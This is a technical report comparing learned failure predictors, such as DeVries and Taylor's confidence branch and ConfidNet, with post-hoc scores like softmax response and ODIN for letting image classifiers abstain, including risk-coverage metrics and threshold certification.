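# Learned failure predictors versus post-hoc confidence for deciding when a neural network should abstain

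## How a classifier abstains, and how abstention is scored

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as labeling a skin lesion benign or malignant. Selective classification, also known as classification with a reject option, lets the model withhold its answer on inputs where it would probably be wrong. Those inputs go to a person, a slower model, or whatever process handled them before. C. K. Chow worked out the basic theory for character recognition in 1957 and returned to it in 1970. Neural networks made the idea more important, because a network can be right 93% of the time and still make some of its mistakes with near-total confidence.

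To abstain well, a system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong without seeing the correct labels. An engineer can train an extra neural module to do this, or compute a confidence score from the classifier's existing outputs. The extra module takes more computation, so it should perform better to justify its use. Comparing the two approaches requires some definitions first, and the result depends a good deal on the choice of metric.

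### Confidence, threshold, coverage

A selective classifier has two parts, a classifier $h$ and a confidence score $g$. The classifier assigns each input $x$ a class $h(x)$, and the score assigns it a number $g(x)$ that is higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. Given a fixed threshold $\tau$, the system outputs $h(x)$ if $g(x) \ge \tau$ and otherwise abstains.

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system does predict. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs alone. On $N$ labelled test examples,

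$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\#\{i : g(x_i) \ge \tau\}}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\#\{i : g(x_i) \ge \tau,\ h(x_i) \ne y_i\}}{\#\{i : g(x_i) \ge \tau\}}.$$

At full coverage, selective risk equals the ordinary error rate. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good, also lowers the risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) plots these curves for networks trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. One vision transformer (ViT-L/16-384) reaches a selective risk of 2% at 61.9% coverage, while another (ViT-B/32-224-SAM) reaches the same risk at only 36.2% coverage.

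A classifier's accuracy limits how good its risk-coverage curve can be. If a classifier with accuracy $a$ has a confidence score that ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one, it makes no errors on the inputs it accepts until coverage exceeds $a$. Beyond that point, the risk at coverage $c$ is $1 - a/c$. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real systems are from this perfect ordering. Part of that distance cannot be eliminated, because some inputs are ambiguous and no score can predict which labels they will have.

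### Softmax response and Chow's rule

The last layer of a neural classifier computes one raw number per class. These numbers are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. A logit can be any real number, so the softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive values that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The softmax response, also called maximum softmax probability or maximum class probability, is the highest of these, here 0.67. It requires no extra computation because the classifier already produces it.

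Two scores that require more computation appear in nearly every comparison, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes both. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a network. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at test time, runs each input through the network many times with different random units off, and averages the softmax outputs. The highest averaged probability is the confidence score. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their softmax outputs in the same way. This multiplies the computation for both training and prediction by the number of networks.

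Chow's rule gives the justification for using softmax response, the largest softmax output, as the confidence score. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 (the 0/1 loss), and an abstention has a loss of $c$. Let $p_{\max}(x)$ be the true probability of the most likely class for input $x$. Answering with that class has an expected loss of $1 - p_{\max}(x)$, so the best policy is to answer exactly when $p_{\max}(x) > 1 - c$. With $c = 0.2$, the system should answer when the top class has more than an 80% chance of being correct. If the softmax outputs are the true probabilities, softmax response equals $p_{\max}$, and thresholding it at $1 - c$ is optimal. A trained confidence score that uses the same input can therefore improve on softmax response only if the softmax outputs are wrong in a way that changes when the system answers.

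One might object that nobody knows what an abstention costs. A hospital may find it easier to demand at most 2% errors, or to say that its staff can review 10% of cases. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, show that this changes less than it seems to. They proved that a fixed cost of abstaining, a ceiling on selective risk and a floor on coverage all lead to the same kind of rule: accept the inputs with the lowest probability of error, up to some threshold, with a possible coin flip for inputs exactly on it. Only the threshold differs. (All three formulations assume that an abstention is equally costly wherever it happens, which fails when a second model with errors of its own takes over the rejected inputs.)

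The same proof from Franc and colleagues requires only a score that puts the inputs in the right order. Chow's rule can work without the exact probabilities that *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says it needs, and which are never available in practice. With $c = 0.2$, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision is the same whether the top class has probability 0.88 or 0.96. A network whose probabilities are all too high can still abstain perfectly if they keep the inputs in the right order and someone adjusts the threshold.

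Real networks often get the order wrong too. In 2023, Cattelan and Silva showed an extreme example in EfficientNet-V2-XL, a very accurate ImageNet classifier. With softmax response as its score, its error rate never falls below 5% at any coverage, and at low coverage the error rate rises as the threshold rises, so its most confident predictions are less reliable than its fairly confident ones. In October 2025, Rabanser and Papernot still found a milder gap between softmax response and perfect ordering on three networks of different sizes trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap more than anything else they tried.

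### Ten predictions, two scores

To compare confidence scores, researchers usually compress the whole risk-coverage curve into one number. The most common choice is AURC, the area under the curve. In the discrete form that Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, uses, one sorts the $N$ test predictions from most to least confident, computes the error rate $R_k$ among the top $k$ for every $k$, and averages:

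$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k.$$

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk expected when coverage is picked at random, so lower is better. It depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones.

Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Because it measures only this ranking and not accuracy, a classifier with 60% accuracy can have a higher failure AUROC than one with 95% accuracy, even though few people would choose to deploy the less accurate one.

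Scores A and B each rank ten predictions, two of them wrong, from most to least confident. The errors are at ranks 6 and 10 under A, and at ranks 8 and 9 under B. There are $8 \times 2 = 16$ pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction. Score A ranks the correct prediction higher in 13 of them (five correct predictions lie above the error at rank 6, and eight above the one at rank 10), for a failure AUROC of 0.81. Score B does so in 14, for 0.875. B also has the better (lower) AURC, at about 0.055 against 0.075.

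| Coverage | Selective risk, score A | Selective risk, score B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 11% | 22% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

So B is better on both summary numbers. But if the hospital can review only one case in ten, coverage is 90%, and score A leaves 11% errors among the accepted predictions while score B leaves 22%. No score could do better than A there, because one rejection can remove only one of the two errors. If the hospital can review three cases in ten, B rejects both errors and A does not. The best score therefore depends on the operating point, which is the coverage or risk at which the system will run. More generally, Cattelan and Silva point out that when two risk-coverage curves cross, AURC cannot be used to tell which is better for a given use.

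AURC also gives heavy weight to the most confident errors. An error at rank 1 enters every average $R_1, R_2, \dots$ and makes the first one 100%. Suppose one score puts the two errors at ranks 1 and 10, and another puts them at ranks 4 and 5. The first score has the better failure AUROC (0.50 against 0.375) but a much worse AURC (0.303 against 0.194). Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found this happening on real data in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. On CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes), the system with both lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC, because the other system made a handful of very confident errors. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC was partly measuring label noise.

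They propose AUGRC, which replaces selective risk with the share of *all* inputs that are both accepted and wrong. For 0/1 errors it has a simple form:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2,$$

where $\text{AUROC}_f$ is failure AUROC and $\text{acc}$ is accuracy. Scores A and B get 0.05 and 0.04. When Traub and colleagues switched from AURC to AUGRC, the top three of 13 confidence scores changed on five of six datasets. AUGRC seems to me-free readers the fairer summary, but it is still an average over coverages, and it too ranks B above A for the hospital that can review only one case in ten.

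### Ranking, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Much confusion in this field comes from treating separate tasks, such as abstention and calibration, as one. Abstention requires a score that ranks errors below correct predictions. Calibration requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, so 80% of predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute difference between each bin's mean confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size.

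A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.8 on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for abstaining because all inputs tie. Models can also differ in calibration while their scores detect failures equally well. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) constructs two models, one with confidences that are a shifted copy of the other's. Their calibration errors differ, but their failure AUROC is identical.

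Any recalibration that strictly preserves order therefore leaves abstention unchanged. Temperature scaling, the most popular recalibration method, nearly does this. It divides all logits by one constant $T$ before the softmax. With two classes this preserves the ranking of inputs, but with more classes it can change it. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* treats it as having no effect on ranking. Suppose one input's top logit exceeds one other logit by 1, a second input's top logit exceeds three others by 2 each, and the remaining logits are negligible. At $T = 1$ the softmax responses are 0.73 for the first input and 0.71 for the second. At $T = 0.5$ they are 0.88 and 0.95, so the order reverses. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge this effect but find it small. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration and left the distance from perfect ordering almost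 unchanged.

Some calibration methods make confidence worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues studied training techniques such as mixup and label smoothing, which reduce overconfidence by lowering the confidence of every prediction. This erases differences between easy and hard examples, so correct and wrong predictions mix in the ranking. They also argue that the conflict is avoidable, and report training methods that improve both calibration and ranking. They found similar damage on ImageNet in a follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024).

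The remaining task is detecting out-of-distribution inputs, usually inputs whose true class the classifier never learned. A blurred photograph of a familiar dog breed may deserve low confidence without being out of distribution, and an unknown animal may look enough like a known one to get high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors which rely on uncertainty confuse being unsure of an input's class with the input being out of distribution.

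*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured the difference between detecting a classifier's failures and detecting unfamiliar inputs. The study applied 21 post-hoc detectors, with no further training, to 56 ResNet-50 models, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. Softmax response reached a failure AUROC of 84.75%, while GRAM, a detector that uses statistics of the network's intermediate layers, reached 50.03%, which is chance level. Yet GRAM separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC of nearly 90%, whether or not the classifier had labeled the familiar ones correctly. Softmax response reached 90.72% on this task when the familiar inputs were correctly classified, but only 67.70% when they were misclassified.

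That last figure is less bad than it looks, because a system that abstains doesn't need to tell unfamiliar inputs from misclassified ones. If the true class is not on the list, every prediction is an error, so the system should reject both kinds of input. A deployed system encounters both, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) criticizes most evaluations for still treating them separately. Milder changes in the data also affect abstention. As Rabanser and Papernot corrupted test images more heavily, the classifiers lost accuracy and their abstention fell further behind perfect ordering.

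### Setting the threshold

None of these metrics determines a threshold. For a target coverage, the threshold can be set at a percentile of the confidence scores on held-out data, such as the 10th for 90% coverage. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) use this method, which needs no labels, throughout *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*.

A target risk does need labels, and some care. If an engineer tries many thresholds and keeps one with an observed error rate just under 5%, luck will have helped to pick it. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), gave an algorithm that returns a threshold together with a guaranteed bound on selective risk. *Learn then Test* (2021) recast the problem as multiple hypothesis testing and demonstrated it on ImageNet with 5,000 labelled calibration images. Gogulapati uses a simple version,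 which goes like this:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration label.
2. For each candidate, count the accepted calibration examples $m$ and the errors $k$ among them, and compute the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, a cautious estimate of how high the true error rate could be given $k$ errors in $m$.
3. Divide the permitted chance of failure, 5%, by the number of rules under test, so that all the bounds hold at once.
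4. Among the candidates whose bound lies below the target, take the one that accepts the most examples. If there is none, certify nothing.

Certifying an error rate takes many labelled examples. With zero errors among $m$ accepted examples, the upper bound on the error rate is $1 - \delta^{1/m}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. Certifying a 5% error rate for one threshold at 95% confidence therefore takes 59 accepted examples with no errors. Gogulapati tests 315 rules together (five scores, 21 thresholds, three sample sizes), which raises the figure to 171. Unsurprisingly, with 250 calibration images, two of the five scores could not certify the 5% target. With 1,000 images, the entropy of the softmax outputs, a close relative of softmax response, accepted 84.82% of test images. The observed error rate was 2.05%, well under the target because the bound is conservative.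 These results come from one network, one dataset and one training run, but the arithmetic of the bound is general.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies the rule of choosing the smallest threshold that controls the risk on the sample, and derives a bound from how stable that choice is when the sample changes slightly. Guarantees like Gogulapati's assume that future inputs come from the same population as the calibration data, so they no longer apply under distribution shift.

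### Two families and what they cost

A learned failure predictor is an extra trained module whose output serves as the confidence score. It may be a branch or head trained with the classifier, or a separate network added afterwards, such as ConfidNet, which estimates the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Post-hoc confidence is a score computed from a trained classifier's outputs, with no extra network and at most a few tuned constants. The simplest example is softmax response. Cattelan and Silva use "post-hoc" more broadly, for any method that leaves the classifier unchanged, which would include ConfidNet.

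The most visible drawback of a learned failure predictor is that it needs training. Training a head alongside the classifier means retraining the classifier, which is unattractive for a large network that someone else trained, and it may change the predictions. A separate network avoids this, although Cattelan and Silva note that a large one can still take a lot of compute to train. The methods also differ in the compute they add for each input. Softmax response adds essentially none, a small head adds little, and a separate network may add nearly as much as a second classifier.

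It is easy to overlook how much labelled held-out data a method needs. Every method needs some to meet a target risk, and a score with tuned constants needs a little more. A failure predictor needs more still, because it learns from the classifier's errors and a good classifier makes few. Gogulapati used 1,000 held-out labelled images to fit a logistic regression that combined softmax response, entropy and a distance between the input's internal features and those typical of its predicted class. The classifier got only 76 of the 1,000 wrong. The combined score reached a failure AUROC of 0.881, while softmax response alone, which required no fitting, reached 0.923.

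## A confidence branch trained with the classifier: DeVries and Taylor, 2018

A network makes many mistakes while it is learning to classify, so training the confidence score at the same time is one way around the shortage of errors that Gogulapati faced with an already trained classifier. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) proposed a simple way to do this. They gave the classifier a second output, a single confidence value, and trained both outputs together using only the usual class labels.

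DeVries and Taylor wanted to detect out-of-distribution images, and they compared methods only on that task. They did not compare how well the methods catch the classifier's ordinary errors, which is the main requirement for abstention.

### Hints at a price

DeVries and Taylor explain the idea with an exam. A student may ask for hints but loses marks for each one. The best strategy is to ask for hints only on questions the student would probably get wrong, so an examiner could estimate the student's confidence from the number of hints.

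DeVries and Taylor add a confidence branch to an ordinary classifier. The branch takes the same last-hidden-layer features that the classifier turns into logits and passes them through one or more fully connected layers to produce a single number. A sigmoid maps that number to a value $c$ between 0 and 1. The classifier still outputs probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for the $M$ classes.

During training, the hint mixes the prediction with the correct answer:

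$$p'_i = c \cdot p_i + (1-c)\, y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. At $c = 1$ there is no hint, and at $c = 0$ the mixed prediction is simply the right answer. The task loss is the usual negative log-likelihood, computed on the mixed prediction, and the price of a hint is a penalty of $-\log c$ with weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} y_i \log p'_i \;-\; \lambda \log c.$$

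Without the penalty, the network could reduce its loss to zero by setting $c = 0$ for every input. After training, it receives no labels or hints. The predicted class comes from $p$, and $c$ is the confidence score.

### What the branch learns

DeVries and Taylor describe this trade-off in words. The following calculation, worked out for this report, finds the best $c$ for a single training example.

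Let $p$ be the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. The mixed probability of that class is $cp + (1-c) = 1 - c(1-p)$, so the loss as a function of $c$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = -\log\bigl(1 - c(1-p)\bigr) - \lambda \log c.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $c(1-p)(1+\lambda) = \lambda$. The loss is convex in $c$, so this point is the minimum unless it lies above 1, in which case the best allowed value is 1:

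$$c^* = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p)}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.2$, the best $c$ is $c^* = 0.625$. The hint raises the mixed probability from 0.2 to 0.5, and the total loss, including the penalty, falls from 1.61 to 1.16. If $p$ is 0.5 or more, $c^* = 1$, because the penalty for a hint would exceed the reduction in classification loss. A smaller $\lambda$ lowers this penalty. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the same example has $c^* = 0.11$, and $c^*$ reaches 1 only when $p$ is above 0.91.

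So the branch learns a function of the true class probability rather than softmax response. The difference matters most when the classifier is confidently wrong. If the classifier gives 95% to a wrong class, softmax response is 0.95, but the correct class gets at most 5%, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the target for $c$ is below 0.1.

However, the branch has to produce $c$ from the features, without the label, so it can only learn what is typical of training images with similar features. If the network misclassifies an image that looks just like many it classified correctly, the image will still get a high $c$.

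The target also stops rising once $p$ is large enough. With $\lambda = 1$, examples with $p = 0.51$ and $p = 0.99$ both have a target of 1, so the loss does little to train the branch to rank the second above the first. That could hurt a system that runs at low coverage, where the order among fairly confident predictions determines which ones it accepts.

### Three repairs

The method as described so far was unreliable. DeVries and Taylor found that $c$ often drifted to 1 for every image as training went on. This follows from the formula, because once the classifier gives the correct class a probability above $1/(1+\lambda)$ on nearly all training images, the best $c$ is 1 on nearly all of them, and the score carries no information.

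DeVries and Taylor responded by adjusting $\lambda$ during training to keep the average penalty $-\log c$ near a budget $\beta$. After each weight update, they raised $\lambda$ if the penalty was above the budget and lowered it if the penalty was below. They used $\beta = 0.3$ in their main experiments and report that values between 0.1 and 1.0 made little difference to detection. If a tenth of the images accounted for the whole penalty at $\beta = 0.3$, the average penalty on those images would be 3, so a typical $c$ for them would be $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05.

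In a toy experiment, DeVries and Taylor trained a small network on 500 points in the plane, with two classes in an XOR pattern (diagonally opposite corners share a class), and repeated this with increasing noise. The branch gave low confidence where the classes overlapped and high confidence elsewhere. But as the noise grew under a fixed budget, the lowest values of $c$ gradually rose, because more points shared the same total penalty and each could have less of it. They conclude that noisier datasets may need a larger $\beta$.

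Another failure was that the classifier could rely on the hints and stop learning difficult distinctions, which DeVries and Taylor call lazily opting for free labels. Under the ordinary loss, an example pushes up the logit of its correct class in proportion to $1-p$. With the best hint in place, and $p$ below the point where hints stop lowering the loss, the push is only $\lambda p$. For $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.01$, that is 0.01 instead of 0.99, so the classifier learns almost nothing from the examples it gets most badly wrong. DeVries and Taylor fixed this by giving hints on only half of each batch. The other half trains the classifier in the normal way, while the branch still gets enough examples to learn from.

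The last problem was overfitting. A large network trained on a small dataset eventually classifies every training image correctly, which leaves the branch no errors to learn from. DeVries and Taylor saw the branch begin to assign low confidence to images that should have been easy. The budget makes this worse because it requires some penalty even when no uncertainty remains. If the classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 99% on every training image, a budget of 0.3 lowers $\lambda$ to about 0.007 and $c$ to 0.74. To keep some training images difficult, they used heavy data augmentation, with random crops, flips and Cutout, which masks random patches of the image.

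Training the confidence branch alongside the classifier only partly solves the shortage of errors. It removes the need for held-out labelled data, but the training task has to stay hard enough that the classifier keeps making errors.

### ODIN, the post-hoc rival

DeVries and Taylor compared their branch with two scores that need no retraining. One was softmax response, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, had tested on both of the tasks in their title. The other was ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It works like this:

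1. Divide the logits by a large temperature $T$, typically 1,000, and take the highest softmax output, $S(x;T)$.
2. Shift every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this score: $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \log S(x;T))$.
3. Run the altered image through the network and use $S(\tilde{x};T)$ as the confidence score.

The temperature changes which logits matter. At such a high $T$, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and all the others. At $T = 1$ a single close rival can pull it down. Liang and colleagues give the example of a dog photograph, where the logit for "cat" is also high but those for vehicles are far below. The image is plainly familiar, and a high temperature stops the cat logit from counting so heavily against it. (For catching ordinary errors this looks like a step backwards, since a close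 second class is a good sign that the classifier may have picked the wrong one.)

To first order, the pixel shift raises the log of the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. This sum tends to be larger for familiar images, so their scores rise more and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images widens.

On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the share of cropped TinyImageNet photographs that passed as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%. It helped much less when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data. When Liang and colleagues trained another DenseNet on 80 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and used the remaining 20 as unfamiliar images, the rate fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

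ODIN is a post-hoc confidence method with two tuned constants, $T$ and $\varepsilon$. It requires a gradient calculation and a second pass through the network for each image. Liang and colleagues tuned the constants on 1,000 held-out images from each out-of-distribution dataset, which a deployed system would seldom have. They report that the choice of tuning images hardly matters. But Hsu and colleagues, in *Generalized ODIN* (2020), point out that the procedure yields a separate $\varepsilon$ for every test set, and they choose their own $\varepsilon$ without any out-of-distribution data.

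### The 2018 results

DeVries and Taylor trained three architectures (DenseNet, WideResNet and VGG13) on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. They averaged every result over five runs. The unfamiliar images were objects and scenes from TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN, cropped or shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The "all images" test pools these sets, so one threshold has to work for all of them.

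Their main metric is the false positive rate at 95% true positives. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar test images score above it, then measure the share of unfamiliar images that also score above it, so a lower rate is better. The table gives this rate on the pooled images, alongside the classification error of the networks trained without and with the branch.

| Training data, network | Softmax response | Branch | ODIN | Branch with pixel shift | Classification error, without / with branch |
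|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, DenseNet | 12.2% | 4.2% | 8.6% | 4.2% | 2.89% / 2.77% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 15.7% | 5.3% | 13.4% | 5.2% | 2.77% / 2.66% |
| SVHN, VGG13 | 14.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 4.1% | 3.05% / 2.98% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 40.9% | 28.9% | 7.8% | 16.2% | 4.17% / 4.39% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 36.1% | 23.3% | 25.0% | 18.9% | 3.25% / 3.46% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 41.6% | 19.2% | 20.2% | 11.2% | 5.28% / 5.44% |

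The branch beat softmax response in all six cases. With VGG13 on CIFAR-10, it cut the false positive rate from 41.6% to 19.2%. For the comparison with ODIN, DeVries and Taylor also shifted the input pixels for their own method, in the direction that raises $c$. With this shift, the branch beat ODIN in five of the six cases. The exception was DenseNet on CIFAR-10, where its false positive rate was 16.2% against ODIN's 7.8%. They tuned the size of the shift for both methods on held-out images from each out-of-distribution set, so these results don't show how well either method would work without such images.

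Classification error rose by about 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and fell slightly on SVHN. DeVries and Taylor regard accuracy as essentially unchanged. That seems fair, though adding 0.2 points to a 4% error rate means about one more mistake for every twenty the classifier already made.

Some of the gains are smaller when measured by detection error, which is the lowest average, across all thresholds, of the rate of rejecting familiar images and the rate of accepting unfamiliar ones. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the branch reduced detection error only from 11.6% to 10.9%, although it reduced the false positive rate by 12 percentage points.

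The pooled test also leaves out images of pure noise, where the branch had its worst result. With VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the branch misclassified 65.7% of uniform-noise images as familiar, compared with 20.7% for softmax response. For Gaussian noise, the figures were 84.1% and 31.1%. With the other two architectures, the branch outperformed softmax response on both kinds of noise, so its behavior on inputs unlike anything in training seems to follow no simple rule.

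Another problem with the design is that softmax response and ODIN ran on networks trained without the branch, while $c$ came from networks trained with it. Because the hints change how the whole network learns, some of the improvement could come from different features, in which case the softmax response of the branch-trained network might have improved as well.

### A threshold from ordinary mistakes

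Setting a threshold is difficult when no unfamiliar images are available. DeVries and Taylor suggest using the classifier's mistakes on held-out images from the familiar dataset as a substitute. They find the threshold that best separates correct from incorrect predictions, then use it to reject unfamiliar images.

Misclassified images were a tolerable substitute for real out-of-distribution images when tuning the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the switch raised the branch's detection error from 9.1% to 10.8% with VGG13 and from 9.7% to 10.6% with WideResNet. The threshold tuned on misclassified images was always stricter, so the system tended to reject too much. But softmax response lost less from the switch, at most 0.6 points, and with DenseNet the ranking reversed, with an error of 12.7% for the branch and 11.8% for softmax response.

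This experiment is the closest the paper comes to testing abstention on ordinary errors. DeVries and Taylor use those errors to choose a threshold, but they again evaluate it on out-of-distribution images.

### How the results held up

Tack and colleagues, in *CSI* (2020), found that two of the test sets, the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images released with ODIN, contain artifacts from faulty resizing that a detector can pick up from simple image statistics. When they repaired the images, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against LSUN fell from 90.7% to 87.5% for softmax response and from 89.2% to 77.7% for a detector trained to recognize rotated images. The flaw helps some scores more than others, so it may have widened the branch's lead. It can't account for the whole lead, because the branch also did well on the cropped images, which involve no resizing. With VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the branch cut the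 false positive rate on cropped TinyImageNet from 42.4% to 20.8%.

More seriously, the advantage did not carry over to harder datasets. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 detection methods under common conditions and dropped the flawed image sets. They used a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and split the unfamiliar images into a harder and an easier group. The figures are AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images, so higher is better.

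| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax response | Branch | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | harder | 88.0% | 89.8% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | easier | 90.7% | 92.9% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | harder | 80.3% | 71.6% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | easier | 77.8% | 68.9% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | harder | 76.0% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet | easier | 85.2% | 83.9% | 89.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the branch still led softmax response by about two points. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images but ten times as many classes, it fell almost nine points behind. It also trailed on ImageNet, and its networks were slightly less accurate on all of these datasets. ODIN's results were also uneven. It did worse than softmax response on CIFAR-10, even though many of its original successes were on that dataset.

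It isn't clear why more classes hurt the branch so much. The XOR experiment suggests that a budget suited to CIFAR-10 may be too small for CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-100 classifier is wrong on nearly a quarter of test images, and if many training images are also uncertain, the budget may not allow a low $c$ for all of them. Repeating the comparison with larger budgets would test this guess.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 confidence scores on VGG-13 networks trained in three ways, one of which used this loss. Learned confidence outputs were among the best at detecting ordinary errors, along with softmax response and similar scores. On out-of-distribution images, other post-hoc scores did best, some computed from the logits and others from the geometry of the last hidden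 layer. The case for the method is therefore now weaker for out-of-distribution detection, its original purpose, than for ordinary errors. The evidence on ordinary errors is also mixed. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues found the branch better than softmax response on CIFAR-10 but worse on their five other datasets.

### What it costs

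The branch adds almost no computation at run time. If the last hidden layer has 512 features, a single-layer branch adds 513 parameters to a network with millions, and one forward pass produces both the prediction and the confidence score. Adding the pixel shift requires a gradient and a second forward pass, as in ODIN.

The method's main drawback is that it requires retraining the classifier with a modified loss, a chosen budget and enough augmentation that the classifier keeps making errors. This takes little work for a small CIFAR-10 network but much more for a large model. ConfidNet, published the following year, avoided retraining by leaving the trained classifier unchanged.

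## A separate network that predicts the true class probability: ConfidNet, 2019

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues trained an extra network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability that an already trained classifier gave to the correct class, using that classifier's features. DeVries and Taylor's loss pushes their branch towards a clipped function of the same probability, although they never named it as a goal. Unlike DeVries and Taylor, Corbière and colleagues tested their score on ordinary errors.

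### Why the true class probability

A confident error has a high softmax response but a low true class probability. When the prediction is correct, the two are equal. Replacing softmax response with the true class probability therefore lowers the score of every error without changing the score of any correct prediction. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues show that correct and wrong predictions overlap heavily in softmax response but hardly at all in true class probability.

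With $K$ classes, the true class probability comes with two guarantees:

- Above $1/2$, the prediction is correct, because the other classes share less than half between them and none can overtake.
- Below $1/K$, the prediction is wrong, because $K$ probabilities that add up to one cannot all be below $1/K$, so some other class has more.

A true class probability between the two values can belong to either a correct prediction or an error. For example, a prediction with a true class probability of 0.4 is correct if the other classes have 0.3 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. This range runs from 0.1 to 0.5 with ten classes and from 0.01 to 0.5 with a hundred. In practice, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between correct predictions and errors in this range. They suggest that overconfidence is the reason, since a network that puts nearly all its probability on one class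 gives the correct class a probability close to either 1 or 0. They also tried a normalized target, the true class probability divided by softmax response, which is exactly 1 for correct predictions and below 1 for errors.

However, the two plots are not a fair comparison, because the true class probability depends on the label, and knowing the label is already enough to separate correct predictions from errors perfectly. The plots show that the true class probability is a good target, but not how much of the separation remains when a network has to estimate that probability from the image.

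### Training, and what the duplicate costs

ConfidNet's training goes like this:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way, then freeze it.
2. For each training image, compute the probability that the frozen classifier gives to the correct class.
3. Attach five dense (fully connected) layers to the classifier's penultimate layer, ending in a sigmoid, and fit their output to these probabilities by squared error.
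4. Copy the encoder, the part of the classifier that turns an image into features. Fine-tune the copy together with the dense layers, at a low learning rate and with dropout switched off.

ConfidNet fine-tunes a copy of the encoder because changing the original would change the predictions. It turns dropout off during this step because the random noise could pull the copy too far from the original, and fine-tuning with dropout on brought no improvement.

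Step 4 also increases the computation required. For the CIFAR datasets, the classifier is VGG-16, whose convolutional layers need about 313 million multiplications for a 32 by 32 image. Five dense layers with 512 inputs and 400 units in each hidden layer add about 0.7 million, or roughly 0.2%. The duplicate encoder adds another 313 million, so the full method adds about as much computation as running a second classifier.

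### Results against dropout and Trust Score

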